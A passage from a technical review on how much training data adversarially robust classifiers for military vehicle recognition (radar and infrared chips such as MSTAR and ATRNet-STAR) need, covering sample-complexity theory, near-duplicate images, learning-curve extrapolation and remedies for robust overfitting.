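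It also makes the guarantee of little use for planning a small dataset. For a linear classifier on 128 × 128 chips, $60v/n$ stays above 100% until there are about 983,000 training chips. Computation is another obstacle. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that relies on repeated robust training needs at least $2^{v+1}-1$ runs, however many chips it has. For linear classifiers, a number of runs proportional to $v$ is enough, but that could still mean thousands. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would improve robust accuracy in practice.

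A less demanding definition of robustness can also reduce the need for data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a class for which resisting all but a small fraction of perturbations can take no more examples than ordinary learning. That may be enough against chance variation in the sensor, but it offers no protection from an adversary who searches for the remaining perturbations.

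### The norm and the spread of the signal

VC dimension ignores the size of a classifier's weights. Rademacher complexity takes it into account by measuring how well a class can fit random labels. Give each training image a random sign $s_i = \pm1$. The complexity is then

$$\mathfrak{R} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sup_{f}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\right]$$

A low value guarantees a small generalisation gap for every classifier in the class. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated what an $\ell_\infty$ adversary adds for linear classifiers whose weights have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $W$. The complexity rises by at most

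$$\varepsilon W\,\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and it can't fall below a constant fraction of this term. With an $\ell_2$ limit on the weights the term is $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$, so doubling the width and height of a chip means four times as many chips to keep it constant. With an $\ell_1$ limit the number of pixels drops out altogether.

The $\ell_1$ limit helps only if a good classifier can ignore most pixels. A weight vector with equal entries has an $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_2$ norm, which cancels the saving. In experiments with 1,000 MNIST training digits, Yin and colleagues found that an $\ell_1$ penalty could reduce the robust generalisation gap. For neural networks with bounded weight matrices, they prove a lower bound on the adversarial complexity that contains $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the ordinary complexity depends on $d$ only logarithmically.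 These bounds do not prove that robust training needs more chips, because they cover every network in the class and training may well find one with a smaller gap.

The spread of the signal matters in the Gaussian model too. Dan and colleagues define an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the separation between the classes after the adversary has erased as much of it as the budget allows. With noise of standard deviation 1 it is

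$$r = 2\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\theta - z\|_2$$

The best learner's robust error exceeds the lowest possible robust error by about $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$. The excess clean error follows the same formula, with $2\|\theta\|_2$ in place of $r$. Both excesses therefore shrink at the rate $d/n$, and robustness increases the excess only through the exponential factor.

For an $\ell_2$ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the robust factor to the clean factor is about $\exp(\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2 - \varepsilon^2/2)$. If $\|\theta\|_2 = 6$, this ratio is 1.8 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 245 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Even at the larger budget, the robust factor is below $10^{-5}$, because the clean factor is only about $10^{-8}$.

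Robust error can also differ greatly between problems with the same length of $\theta$. Dan and colleagues compare two pairs of classes with $\|\theta\|_2 = 6$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $6/\sqrt d$. In the first pair, the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all pixels, so the adversary can erase it and the robust error is 50% even with unlimited data. The robust error on a 128 × 128 chip can be about one in a billion for the second pair, whose whole difference is in one pixel. A vehicle that stands out through a few strong radar reflections is closer to the one-pixel case than a faint infrared target is.

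### Classes with room to spare

Images of different vehicles may not overlap, unlike Gaussian classes, which always overlap a little. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study the case where some linear classifier has zero robust error. In that case, how much extra data robust training needs depends on how much space is left between the classes after the adversary has used its whole budget.

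When perturbations leave no space between the classes, only one boundary is perfectly robust. To find it, a learner needs training chips close to the edge of each class, and the number needed grows with the number of pixels. For any learner, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times $d/n$. Clean accuracy is much easier to achieve, because any boundary between the unaltered classes will do. The clean error is at most a constant times $1/n$, provided the gap between those classes is not tiny compared with the overall spread of the data.

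If a gap of width $\kappa$ remains on each side of the boundary, the dependence on $d$ disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a simple algorithm that goes through the training chips one at a time. It finds the worst perturbation of each chip against the current weights, and if the result is misclassified, it adds the perturbed chip to the weights (with its sign flipped for trucks). The expected robust error is at most a constant times

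$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\kappa^2 n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two images, perturbations included. Halving the remaining gap quadruples the number of chips in this bound. A modest increase in $\varepsilon$ can therefore be very expensive if it uses up most of the gap.

### The size of the network

Even when classes are widely separated, a network of practical size may not be robust on new images. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) consider two well-separated classes and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network only moderately larger than the training set requires can be robust on the training images. To be robust on new images as well, it may need to be exponentially large in $d$, and below that size a constant generalisation gap remains.

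A smaller size, $\exp(O(k))$, is enough if the images lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A noise-free image of a rigid vehicle depends on a few quantities such as azimuth, depression angle and turret position, which would make $k$ small. Speckle, however, varies almost independently across the image and moves each chip off the surface. A related theorem in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) links low robust accuracy to data that become harder to fit after perturbation, since a network may then rely on simple features that an adversary can easily alter.

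### When more data makes things worse

Under some conditions, extra training chips worsen a robust classifier's performance on unaltered images. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) trained robust classifiers on growing samples and measured their loss on unaltered test data. Their results do not show that robust error rises with more data.

Their main model is again a pair of Gaussian classes, with a loss equal to minus the score of the correct class and a cap on the size of each weight. More data always helps if the budget is small compared with every entry of $\theta$, but if the budget exceeds every entry, the clean loss eventually rises with each additional chip. This happens because robust training keeps a pixel only if its average over the training chips exceeds $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. Suppose the true average is 1, the noise has standard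 deviation 2 and the budget is 1.5. With one training chip, the pixel gets a weight of the correct sign 40% of the time and of the wrong sign 11% of the time, so on balance it helps on clean chips. With 100 chips, the estimate is close to 1 and the pixel gets no weight more than 99% of the time. Dropping the pixel is correct against this adversary, but the model also loses the pixel's benefit on clean chips.

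Min and colleagues also report an intermediate range of budgets in which the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. Their proof for the Gaussian model is doubtful, because it gives a pixel whose average is below $\varepsilon$ a weight of the opposite sign, although a weight of zero has a lower robust loss. Setting those weights to zero removes the intermediate rise but not the harm from a large budget. Their one-dimensional simulation, which counts classification errors, is better evidence for the intermediate range, since the rise and fall appear at budgets between 0.7 and 1.0 times the class average. In a two-dimensional test with a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between classes, the clean loss rose with more data at a budget of 0.7, with class averages of 1 in each coordinate. If clean accuracy falls as chips are added, it is therefore worth checking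 whether the training budget is too large for the differences between the classes.

### Which assumptions vehicle chips plausibly meet

Vehicle images from all three sensors violate the assumption that each pixel takes one of two values, though a high threshold might bring radar images closer to it. The conditions under which more data does harm also seem unlikely to hold for distinct vehicles at a perturbation limit of 8/255, at least where strong reflections distinguish them. They are more likely to hold for two variants of the same tank, or for a small infrared target barely warmer than the ground.

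The MSTAR classes can plausibly be separated to some extent at that budget, since the networks of Wickramasinghe and colleagues reached up to 84% robust accuracy. A linear classifier is much less likely to separate them, because turning a vehicle moves its bright points to different pixels. The favourable $1/n$ rate may therefore apply only after a network has converted the chips into features that depend less on pose, but a small change in the pixels can change those features a lot.

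A fixed network has a finite VC dimension, so the 2026 guarantees apply to it in principle, but with a few hundred chips per class they are too loose to be informative. All these theorems also assume that training chips are drawn independently from the test distribution, but neighbouring views of one vehicle are not independent. Still, the theory gives good reason to expect a smaller extra need for data when vehicles differ strongly in a few places and the budget is well below those differences.

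## Finding out how far a target dataset falls short

The owner of a real dataset has to measure how many chips it lacks, because the number can't be calculated from the theoretical formulas. The first step is to count the independent examples in the dataset. The second is to train on progressively larger parts of it and plot clean and robust accuracy against size. The count comes first because a test set full of near-copies of the training images makes the plotted accuracy higher than it should be.

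### What the public datasets contain

| Dataset | Images | Targets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, usual split | 2,747 training and 2,425 test chips | Ten vehicles, one per class | Full circle of azimuth; depression angle 17° for training, 15° for testing |
| SAMPLE | 806 training and 539 test pairs | Ten vehicles, one per class | Azimuth 10° to 80°; depression angle 14° to 16° for training, 17° for testing |
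| FUSAR-Ship | 5,243 chips | 98 subclasses, mostly ships | Satellite radar, various sea backgrounds |
| ATRNet-STAR | 97,375 chips | 40 types of civilian vehicle | Five scenes, four depression angles, two radar bands |

MSTAR has plenty of chips but very few vehicles. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) lists 232 to 299 training chips and a single serial number for each class, so every chip of the T72 tank shows the same T72. A larger version of the split adds two more vehicles each for the T72 and the BMP2, an infantry fighting vehicle, bringing the total to 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux point out that the training and test chips show the same vehicles in the same configuration, on the same spots and at almost the same azimuths, and differ mainly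 by two degrees of depression angle. In *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, Banas, Hill and colleagues considered scores from this split overly optimistic and trained on simulated chips instead.

SAMPLE pairs each measured chip with a simulated one of the same vehicle at the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how each computer model was adjusted to match photographs of one particular vehicle, down to small hatches, because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 cm. The dataset has about 81 training pairs per class, all within a 70° sector. The measured chips for five of the ten classes come from MSTAR, so SAMPLE is not a fresh test for a classifier trained on MSTAR.

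FUSAR-Ship averages 53 chips per subclass, but most of the chips belong to a few subclasses. A satellite records whichever ships are in view, so FUSAR-Ship probably includes many more individual ships than MSTAR does vehicles. However, Liu and colleagues note that ship datasets can take their labels from global ship-tracking systems and that errors in those labels remain a significant problem.

ATRNet-STAR covers far more varied conditions than MSTAR, but its published total of 194,324 images counts every image twice, once in ground coordinates and once along the radar's line of sight. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives the number of chips as 97,375. Many of these show the same pose in a different radar band or polarisation (the orientation of the transmitted and received waves). The 15,360 chips from the sandstone scene cover 40 vehicle types, each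 recorded at 4 depression angles and 12 azimuths in 2 bands and 4 polarisations. Each type therefore has 384 chips in this scene but only 48 views.

For video such as the US Army's infrared footage and Ukraine's battlefield frames, the number of vehicles, places and separate recordings is also more informative than the number of frames. By contrast, most of the web photographs that Fokkinga and colleagues collected probably show different vehicles in different places, so 24 of them may contain more independent examples of a class than 275 MSTAR chips.

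### Why neighbouring views add so little

Two chips of a class are independent if one gives no information about the other beyond their class. Two chips of the same tank taken a degree apart are not independent, because they share its fuel drums and dents, the ground around it and the radar. Shaya calls such chips near-duplicates and does not split them at random, since that would put them on both sides of the split.

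A test set can be too similar to the training set to reveal a dataset's gaps, as may have happened in *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024). Its simulated chips were spaced one degree apart in azimuth and split 7:3 into training and test sets, and the classifier got every test chip right. If the split was random, about 91% of the test chips had a training chip one degree away.

Liu and colleagues split ATRNet-STAR 7:3 at random for their main benchmark. In the sandstone scene, each chip has seven siblings that show the same vehicle from the same angle in another band or polarisation. The chance that a test chip has no sibling in the training set is about 1 in 4,600. A ConvNeXt network (a modern image classifier) trained on one band scored 88% on the other, so these siblings are largely redundant. ConvNeXt scored 21% when trained on a 60° sector of azimuth and tested on the rest of the circle, even though it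 had more than 18,000 training chips.

Processing can multiply the number of images without adding new views. *FACTUAL* (2024) follows the common practice of cutting random 88 × 88 patches from the MSTAR chips, which produces 27,000 training images. The patches can train a network to tolerate off-centre vehicles, but they still show the same few vehicles.

The Gaussian model can put a rough price on this. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the noise variance in each pixel belongs to the vehicle and is identical in all its chips, while the rest is new in every chip. Then $m$ chips of each of $k$ vehicles estimate the class template only as precisely as

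$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho} \ \le\ \frac{k}{\rho}$$

independent chips would. Take $\rho = 0.5$, an invented value, and a training set with one tank and one truck. However many chips the trainer collects of these two vehicles, $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds 4. Thousands of chips of one tank and one truck would therefore do no better on other tanks and trucks than four independent chips, which left a robust error of 23% in the worked example. A second tank and a second truck would raise the limit to 8 and could reduce the robust error to 0.3%.

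### The background as a shortcut

Chips of one vehicle also share a background, and in MSTAR this background can reveal the class. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the images of an MSTAR class often come from the same place. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 chip, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel-wide border of ground. A network trained and tested on these borders identified the class correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the equivalent test on ATRNet-STAR, accuracy was 63%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

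The ordinary MSTAR test cannot reveal whether a network relies on the background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the backgrounds of the training and test chips are correlated, so a network that overfits to the ground loses little test accuracy. Testing in different scenes can reveal this reliance. Shaya trained a network on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes of ATRNet-STAR and tested it in the city, factory and woodland scenes, where it scored 23%. A network given only the vehicle scored 31%, so including the background lowered accuracy.

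All of these accuracies were measured on unperturbed images. Reliance on the background could do even more harm under attack, because a pixel budget lets the adversary change the ground as well as the vehicle, and faint ground texture may be easier to overwrite than a bright reflection. Shaya's controls take only two extra training runs, one with the background alone and one with the vehicle alone, and a trainer could repeat both with adversarial training.

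### Testing on a different vehicle of the same class

A more direct way to find out how much one vehicle reveals about its class is to test on another. Camus and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper with the two MSTAR classes that have three vehicles each. They trained a standard network on all ten classes but kept only one T72 and one BMP2 in the training set, then tested it on all three vehicles of each class. These are the accuracies for the T72, averaged over 100 training runs:

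| T72 in the training set | Tested on no. 132 | Tested on no. 812 | Tested on no. s7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 132 | 93% | 65% | 65% |
| No. 812 | 72% | 96% | 72% |
| No. s7 | 71% | 84% | 91% |

Accuracy averaged 93% when the test and training vehicles were the same and 72% when they were different. For the BMP2, it fell from 80% to 68%.

The drop depends heavily on which vehicles are used. The network trained on T72 no. s7 lost only 7 points on no. 812 but 20 on no. 132, and one of the BMP2 networks did slightly better on another vehicle than on the one it was trained on. A test with a single held-out vehicle could therefore overstate or understate the drop. Camus and colleagues stress that the experiment covers only two classes. It also measured only clean accuracy, so the drop in robust accuracy is unknown.

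Depression angle needs the same record-keeping. Shaya trained a network on 230 ATRNet-STAR chips per type and tested it at depression angles missing from its training set. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, compared with 83% to 89% for networks tested at the one angle they had trained on. Spreading the 230 chips over more angles did not help on average.

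Uneven coverage can be worse than a gap that all classes share. In one of Shaya's tests, the nearest training angle was 45° from the test angle for every type, and accuracy was 22%. When 30 of the 40 types had training chips at the test angle, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9%. The network assigned about 90% of their chips to the 30 types it had seen at that angle.

The count should therefore list the individual vehicles, sites, separate recordings, depression angles and azimuth sectors for each class. Ideally, the test set shares no vehicle or site with the training set. Eight of the ten MSTAR classes have only one vehicle, so results for those classes show how well a classifier recognises that vehicle, not the class.

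### Drawing the two learning curves

A learning curve plots a classifier's accuracy or error against the number of training images. Schmidt and colleagues drew such curves for clean and robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They took random subsets with equal numbers of images per class, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained networks on every subset with several perturbation budgets, then attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at several test budgets. For each subset size and test budget, they plotted the best result from any network, to estimate the accuracy achievable with that much data rather than the performance of one training recipe.

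On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show the curves levelling off, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues published plots but no table of values, so their results don't give an exact multiple. They also found that ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, while adversarial training with the largest budget gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget. A fair comparison therefore needs ordinarily trained networks to measure clean accuracy and adversarially trained ones to measure robust accuracy, because an adversarially trained network understates the clean accuracy that the images can support.

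A trainer can apply the same method to a target dataset with, for example, 25, 50, 100 and 200 images per class. Small subsets vary a lot by chance, so each size needs several random draws. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), which estimates training-set sizes for motion-sensor data, uses repeated draws at every size and keeps the test set fixed. Five draws, four sizes and two kinds of training make 40 training runs, which is practical for datasets this small. Picking the best network by its test score, as Schmidt and colleagues did, is riskier with a few hundred test chips, because its score may be high just by chance. Choosing the settings and the stopping point on separate validation chips is safer.

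The horizontal distance between the two curves is the extra data that robustness requires. If clean accuracy reaches 80% with 40 images per class and robust accuracy reaches 80% with 200, robustness at that level and budget requires five times as many images. The multiple may differ at 90% or with another budget.

### The curves that exist for target data

Clean learning curves for MSTAR go back to before deep networks became standard in the field. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) plotted error against training-set size for several older methods, because MSTAR has so few images per class relative to the number of pixels in each. More recent methods need remarkably few images. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* (2023) reports these results:

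| Training images per class | Clean accuracy | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 96.7% | 3.3% |

*Causal SAR ATR with Limited Data via Dual Invariance* (2023) uses another method and reports more than 99% accuracy with over 60 images per class. By this measure, MSTAR has several times more training images than necessary.

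The curve is suspiciously steep, though. Between 5 and 20 images per class, each doubling of the training set more than halved the error. If error is proportional to $n^{-b}$, the exponent $b$ is about 1.2 over this range. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for deep learning in general. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) found an exponent of 0.62 and suggests low variety as one possible reason, since two soybean plants differ mainly in the number and position of their leaves. Low variety is a likely explanation for MSTAR too. With 20 chips spread around one vehicle, neighbouring chips are 18° apart on average, and each extra chip brings the training set closer to test chips of that same vehicle.

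Accuracy rises more slowly with training-set size when the dataset is harder. Liu and colleagues combined the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR with the ten MSTAR classes and trained networks on different fractions of the images. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the training-set size, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Even the best network reached only 85% with the full training set.

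A non-exhaustive search found no robust learning curves on radar, infrared or optical target data. Some published results give robust accuracy at a single training-set size, such as those Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured with the full MSTAR training set. A single result cannot show whether twice as many chips would have added 1 percentage point or 10. Adversarially training networks on nested subsets of MSTAR would be an easy way to start filling this gap, although the curve would apply only to MSTAR's ten vehicles on the ground where they were imaged.

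### From a curve to a number of images

If the curve is still rising at the full size of the dataset, a trainer can try to extend it. The usual assumption is a power law,

$$e(n) = a\,n^{-b},$$

where $e(n)$ is the error with $n$ images per class. Two measurements, $e_1$ at $n_1$ and $e_2$ at $n_2$, determine the exponent and the number of images needed for a target error $e^*$:

$$b = \frac{\ln(e_1/e_2)}{\ln(n_2/n_1)}, \qquad n^* = n_2\left(\frac{e_2}{e^*}\right)^{1/b}$$

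As an invented example, suppose the robust error is 40% with 100 images per class and 30% with 200. The exponent is then $\ln(4/3)/\ln 2 \approx 0.415$, and reaching a robust error of 15% takes $200 \times 2^{1/0.415}$, or about 1,060, images per class.

Now suppose the second measurement had been 32% instead of 30%. The exponent would fall to 0.322 and the estimate would rise to about 2,100. On a test set of 250 chips, that difference is five chips, which could easily be chance. The estimate is so sensitive because calculating it involves raising a number to the power $1/b$, so a small change in the slope has a large effect far along the curve.

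The estimate depends just as much on the assumed shape of the error curve. Some errors may remain however many images are added, for example because the perturbation budget is large enough to make two similar vehicles indistinguishable. If 10 percentage points of the error are permanent, the original measurements of 40% and 30% imply that about 2,140 images are needed. If 15 points are permanent, no number of images will reach the target. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish between these cases.

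On the clean MSTAR data, extending the power law from the errors at 5 and 10 images per class predicts a 5.1% error at 20 images, close to the measured 5.0%. Extending it from the errors at 2 and 5 images predicts 7.4% at 25 images, but the measured error was 3.3%. This second forecast would also have estimated that reaching a 5% error takes about 41 images per class, when 20 were enough.

The smallest subsets are a poor guide because learning curves often follow a different pattern at first. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* describes an initial region in which a model does little better than guessing, before the power law sets in. In the plant experiment, the power law held only above about 900 images. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) uses a curve that can change shape at small sizes, which usually gave better estimates than a single power law.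 Robust accuracy may need more data than clean accuracy to leave the initial region, as it did in the Gaussian example.

Early measurements can still be useful. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that on chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at 50 training examples strongly correlated with a classifier's eventual performance. Its classifiers started from a large pretrained model, which may have helped. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) says the accuracy of such extrapolations varies and cites better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere to their pilot sample.

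The most detailed test of the method, *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), used photographs. It fitted four kinds of curve to results from nested subsets. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs, the network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. With only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images (500 per class), which is still more than most military datasets contain, the error in predicting accuracy on larger sets was about 39 points for the power law and about 8 for an arctangent curve.

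Mahmood and colleagues found that each kind of curve tends to err in one direction. The power law usually underestimates how much data is needed, so the 1,060 in the invented example is more likely to be too low than too high. They recommend fitting several kinds of curve to get a range, and collecting data in up to five rounds with a new fit after each. In that example, this could mean collecting another 200 images per class and measuring again before paying for the remaining 660. Using any of their four curves means assuming that more data always helps, but Min and colleagues showed that this can be false for the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models.

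Any such forecast also assumes that the new images will be as varied as the old ones. Enlarging a random subset of MSTAR's usual split adds images but no vehicles, because even the smallest subset contains all ten. A curve based on these subsets can predict the benefit of more views of the same T72, but not of a second T72. Estimating the benefit of a second vehicle requires a curve that keeps the number of images fixed and increases the number of vehicles they come from. MSTAR can support such a curve only for the T72 and the BMP2, and only up to three vehicles each.

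## Training on a small dataset without robust overfitting

A learning curve shows what accuracy a dataset can support only if the trainer stops each run at a good time. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then falls, which is called robust overfitting. The standard remedy is to stop at the peak, but finding it requires setting aside labelled images, and a small dataset has few to spare.

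### How robust accuracy falls during training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training on four photograph datasets. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test accuracy rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

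| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (500 images per class) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust accuracy also fell under $\ell_2$ budgets, though by only 1 to 3 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the fall and gave a lower peak. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy at the peak and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained.

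Clean accuracy does not show when robust overfitting occurs. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.1% at the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and 86.6% at the end of training, so someone who chose a checkpoint by clean accuracy alone would keep the less robust network.

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting, one at a time, on a smaller network. Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, gave 53.1%. Penalties on large weights gave 45% to 47% at the end of training. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, gave 51.2%, and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, gave 50.9%. None of these exceeded 53.7%, even at its best checkpoint. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled images gave 59.8%, the only clear improvement.

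### Competing explanations

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this amounts to adding label errors. A perturbation may make a truck look partly like a car, but the image is still labelled as a truck with complete certainty, and a network that fits such labels exactly is fitting noise. To test this, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and trained a network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. Test accuracy still peaked and then fell when the perturbations were fairly large, such as 16/255. Random noise of up to 80/255, which does not push an image towards another class, caused no fall. The experiment shows that mismatched labels can cause overfitting, but not that they cause most of it at 8/255.

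Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also attribute robust overfitting to the labels, specifically those of hard images that lie close to another class. They found no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets, where labels should stay accurate. Two networks they trained separately had trouble with much the same images (a rank correlation of 0.85), so the difficulty comes from the images rather than from one network's starting point. Both findings fit this explanation, but neither tests it directly.

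Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to the easy images instead. Robust accuracy still fell when they removed training images with large loss under attack, but not when they removed those with small loss. The most harmful images were those whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. The network may have just memorised some of these images, in which case the two theories partly describe the same images at different stages. Removing images is a more direct test than a correlation, but removing every image that the network already fits well also keeps it from fitting the training set closely, which could prevent overfitting whatever the cause.

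Another explanation for robust overfitting is that the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured how much the loss under attack rises when the weights move slightly in a random direction. Moving the weights barely changed the loss until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103. After that, the loss became increasingly sensitive as the robust generalisation gap widened. Low sensitivity is not enough by itself, though, since the early-stopped network was the least sensitive of those they compared but not the most robust.

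*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "car" when the image shows a truck. Late in training, a network can therefore reduce its training loss by ignoring them. Wei and colleagues found that networks relied increasingly on shared features until the most robust checkpoint, then relied on them less. This evidence is again correlational. If the explanation is right, it matters for military vehicles, since many classes share tracks, wheels and turrets.

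Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation for robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further recent explanations based on the stability of training, its dynamics and the complexity of what the network has to represent.

### Remedies and their measured gains

**Weight perturbation.** Wu and colleagues train the network to keep its loss low even when its weights are slightly wrong:

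$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights, and $\gamma$ limits its size in each layer $l$ relative to that layer's weights. In each update, PGD first perturbs the images in the batch. One gradient step then shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the batch's loss, and the trainer computes the ordinary update at the shifted weights before undoing the shift. This adds about 8% to training time. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy against PGD rose from 52.8% to 55.4%, and robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 44.4% to 54.7%. A small random shift had almost no effect. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting, and finds that too large a shift lowers even the best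 robust accuracy.

**Softer labels.** In self-distillation, the trainer adversarially trains one network, then trains a second of the same design on a mixture of the true labels and the first network's predictions. If a chip's true label is T72 and the first network predicts 70% T72, 20% T62 and 10% other classes, an equal mixture gives 85%, 10% and 5%, so training pushes the second network less strongly towards certainty. Temporal ensembling does something similar in one run by penalising predictions that differ from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image.

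The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a set of three white-box attacks and one that uses only the network's outputs. All rows use similar small networks, and the three papers' results for plain adversarial training differ by less than a percentage point.

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.7% | 41.8% | Dong, Xu and colleagues |
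| Same softening for every label | 49.0% | 44.4% | Dong, Xu and colleagues |
| Self-distillation and weight averaging | 50.4% | 49.8% | Dong, Xu and colleagues |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | Dong, Xu and colleagues |
| Self-distillation with tuned mixture | 49.1% | 48.8% | Dong, Liu and Shang |
| Weight perturbation aimed at small-loss images | 50.7% | 50.3% | Yu and colleagues |

Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the combination of self-distillation and weight averaging. It improves the best checkpoints by at most 3 points, but most of the last checkpoints by 7 or 8. The gain at the last checkpoint matters more when there are too few images to identify the best one.

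Judging these methods requires a strong attack. Yu and colleagues also tried scaling up the loss of small-loss images. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD appeared to rise from 52.3% to 56.9%, but under AutoAttack it was only 28.1%, far below that of plain adversarial training.

**Weight averaging.** The trainer keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ that follows the first with a delay, and uses it for testing:

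$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used $\tau = 0.999$, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates. With random shifts of the training images, averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.7% to 54.4%. Without averaging, CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, was no better than shifts at the best checkpoint, but with averaging it reached 57.5%. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that CutMix keeps robust accuracy steady late in training, so the average combines many equally good networks that make different mistakes.

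The value of $\tau$ does not carry over to a small dataset. In the original experiments, 1,000 updates took about ten epochs. With 800 chips in batches of 128, the same number of updates takes 160 epochs, so the average would still include weights from long before the peak. Averaging over ten epochs of this smaller dataset requires a $\tau$ of about 0.984.

These remedies date from 2020 to 2022, and their gains were measured on photographs, with at least 500 training images per class. Wei and colleagues later found that networks trained with self-distillation kept using shared features to the end of training, which helps explain that remedy. Their work does not show how large the gains would be on vehicle chips.

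### When to stop with 80 images per class

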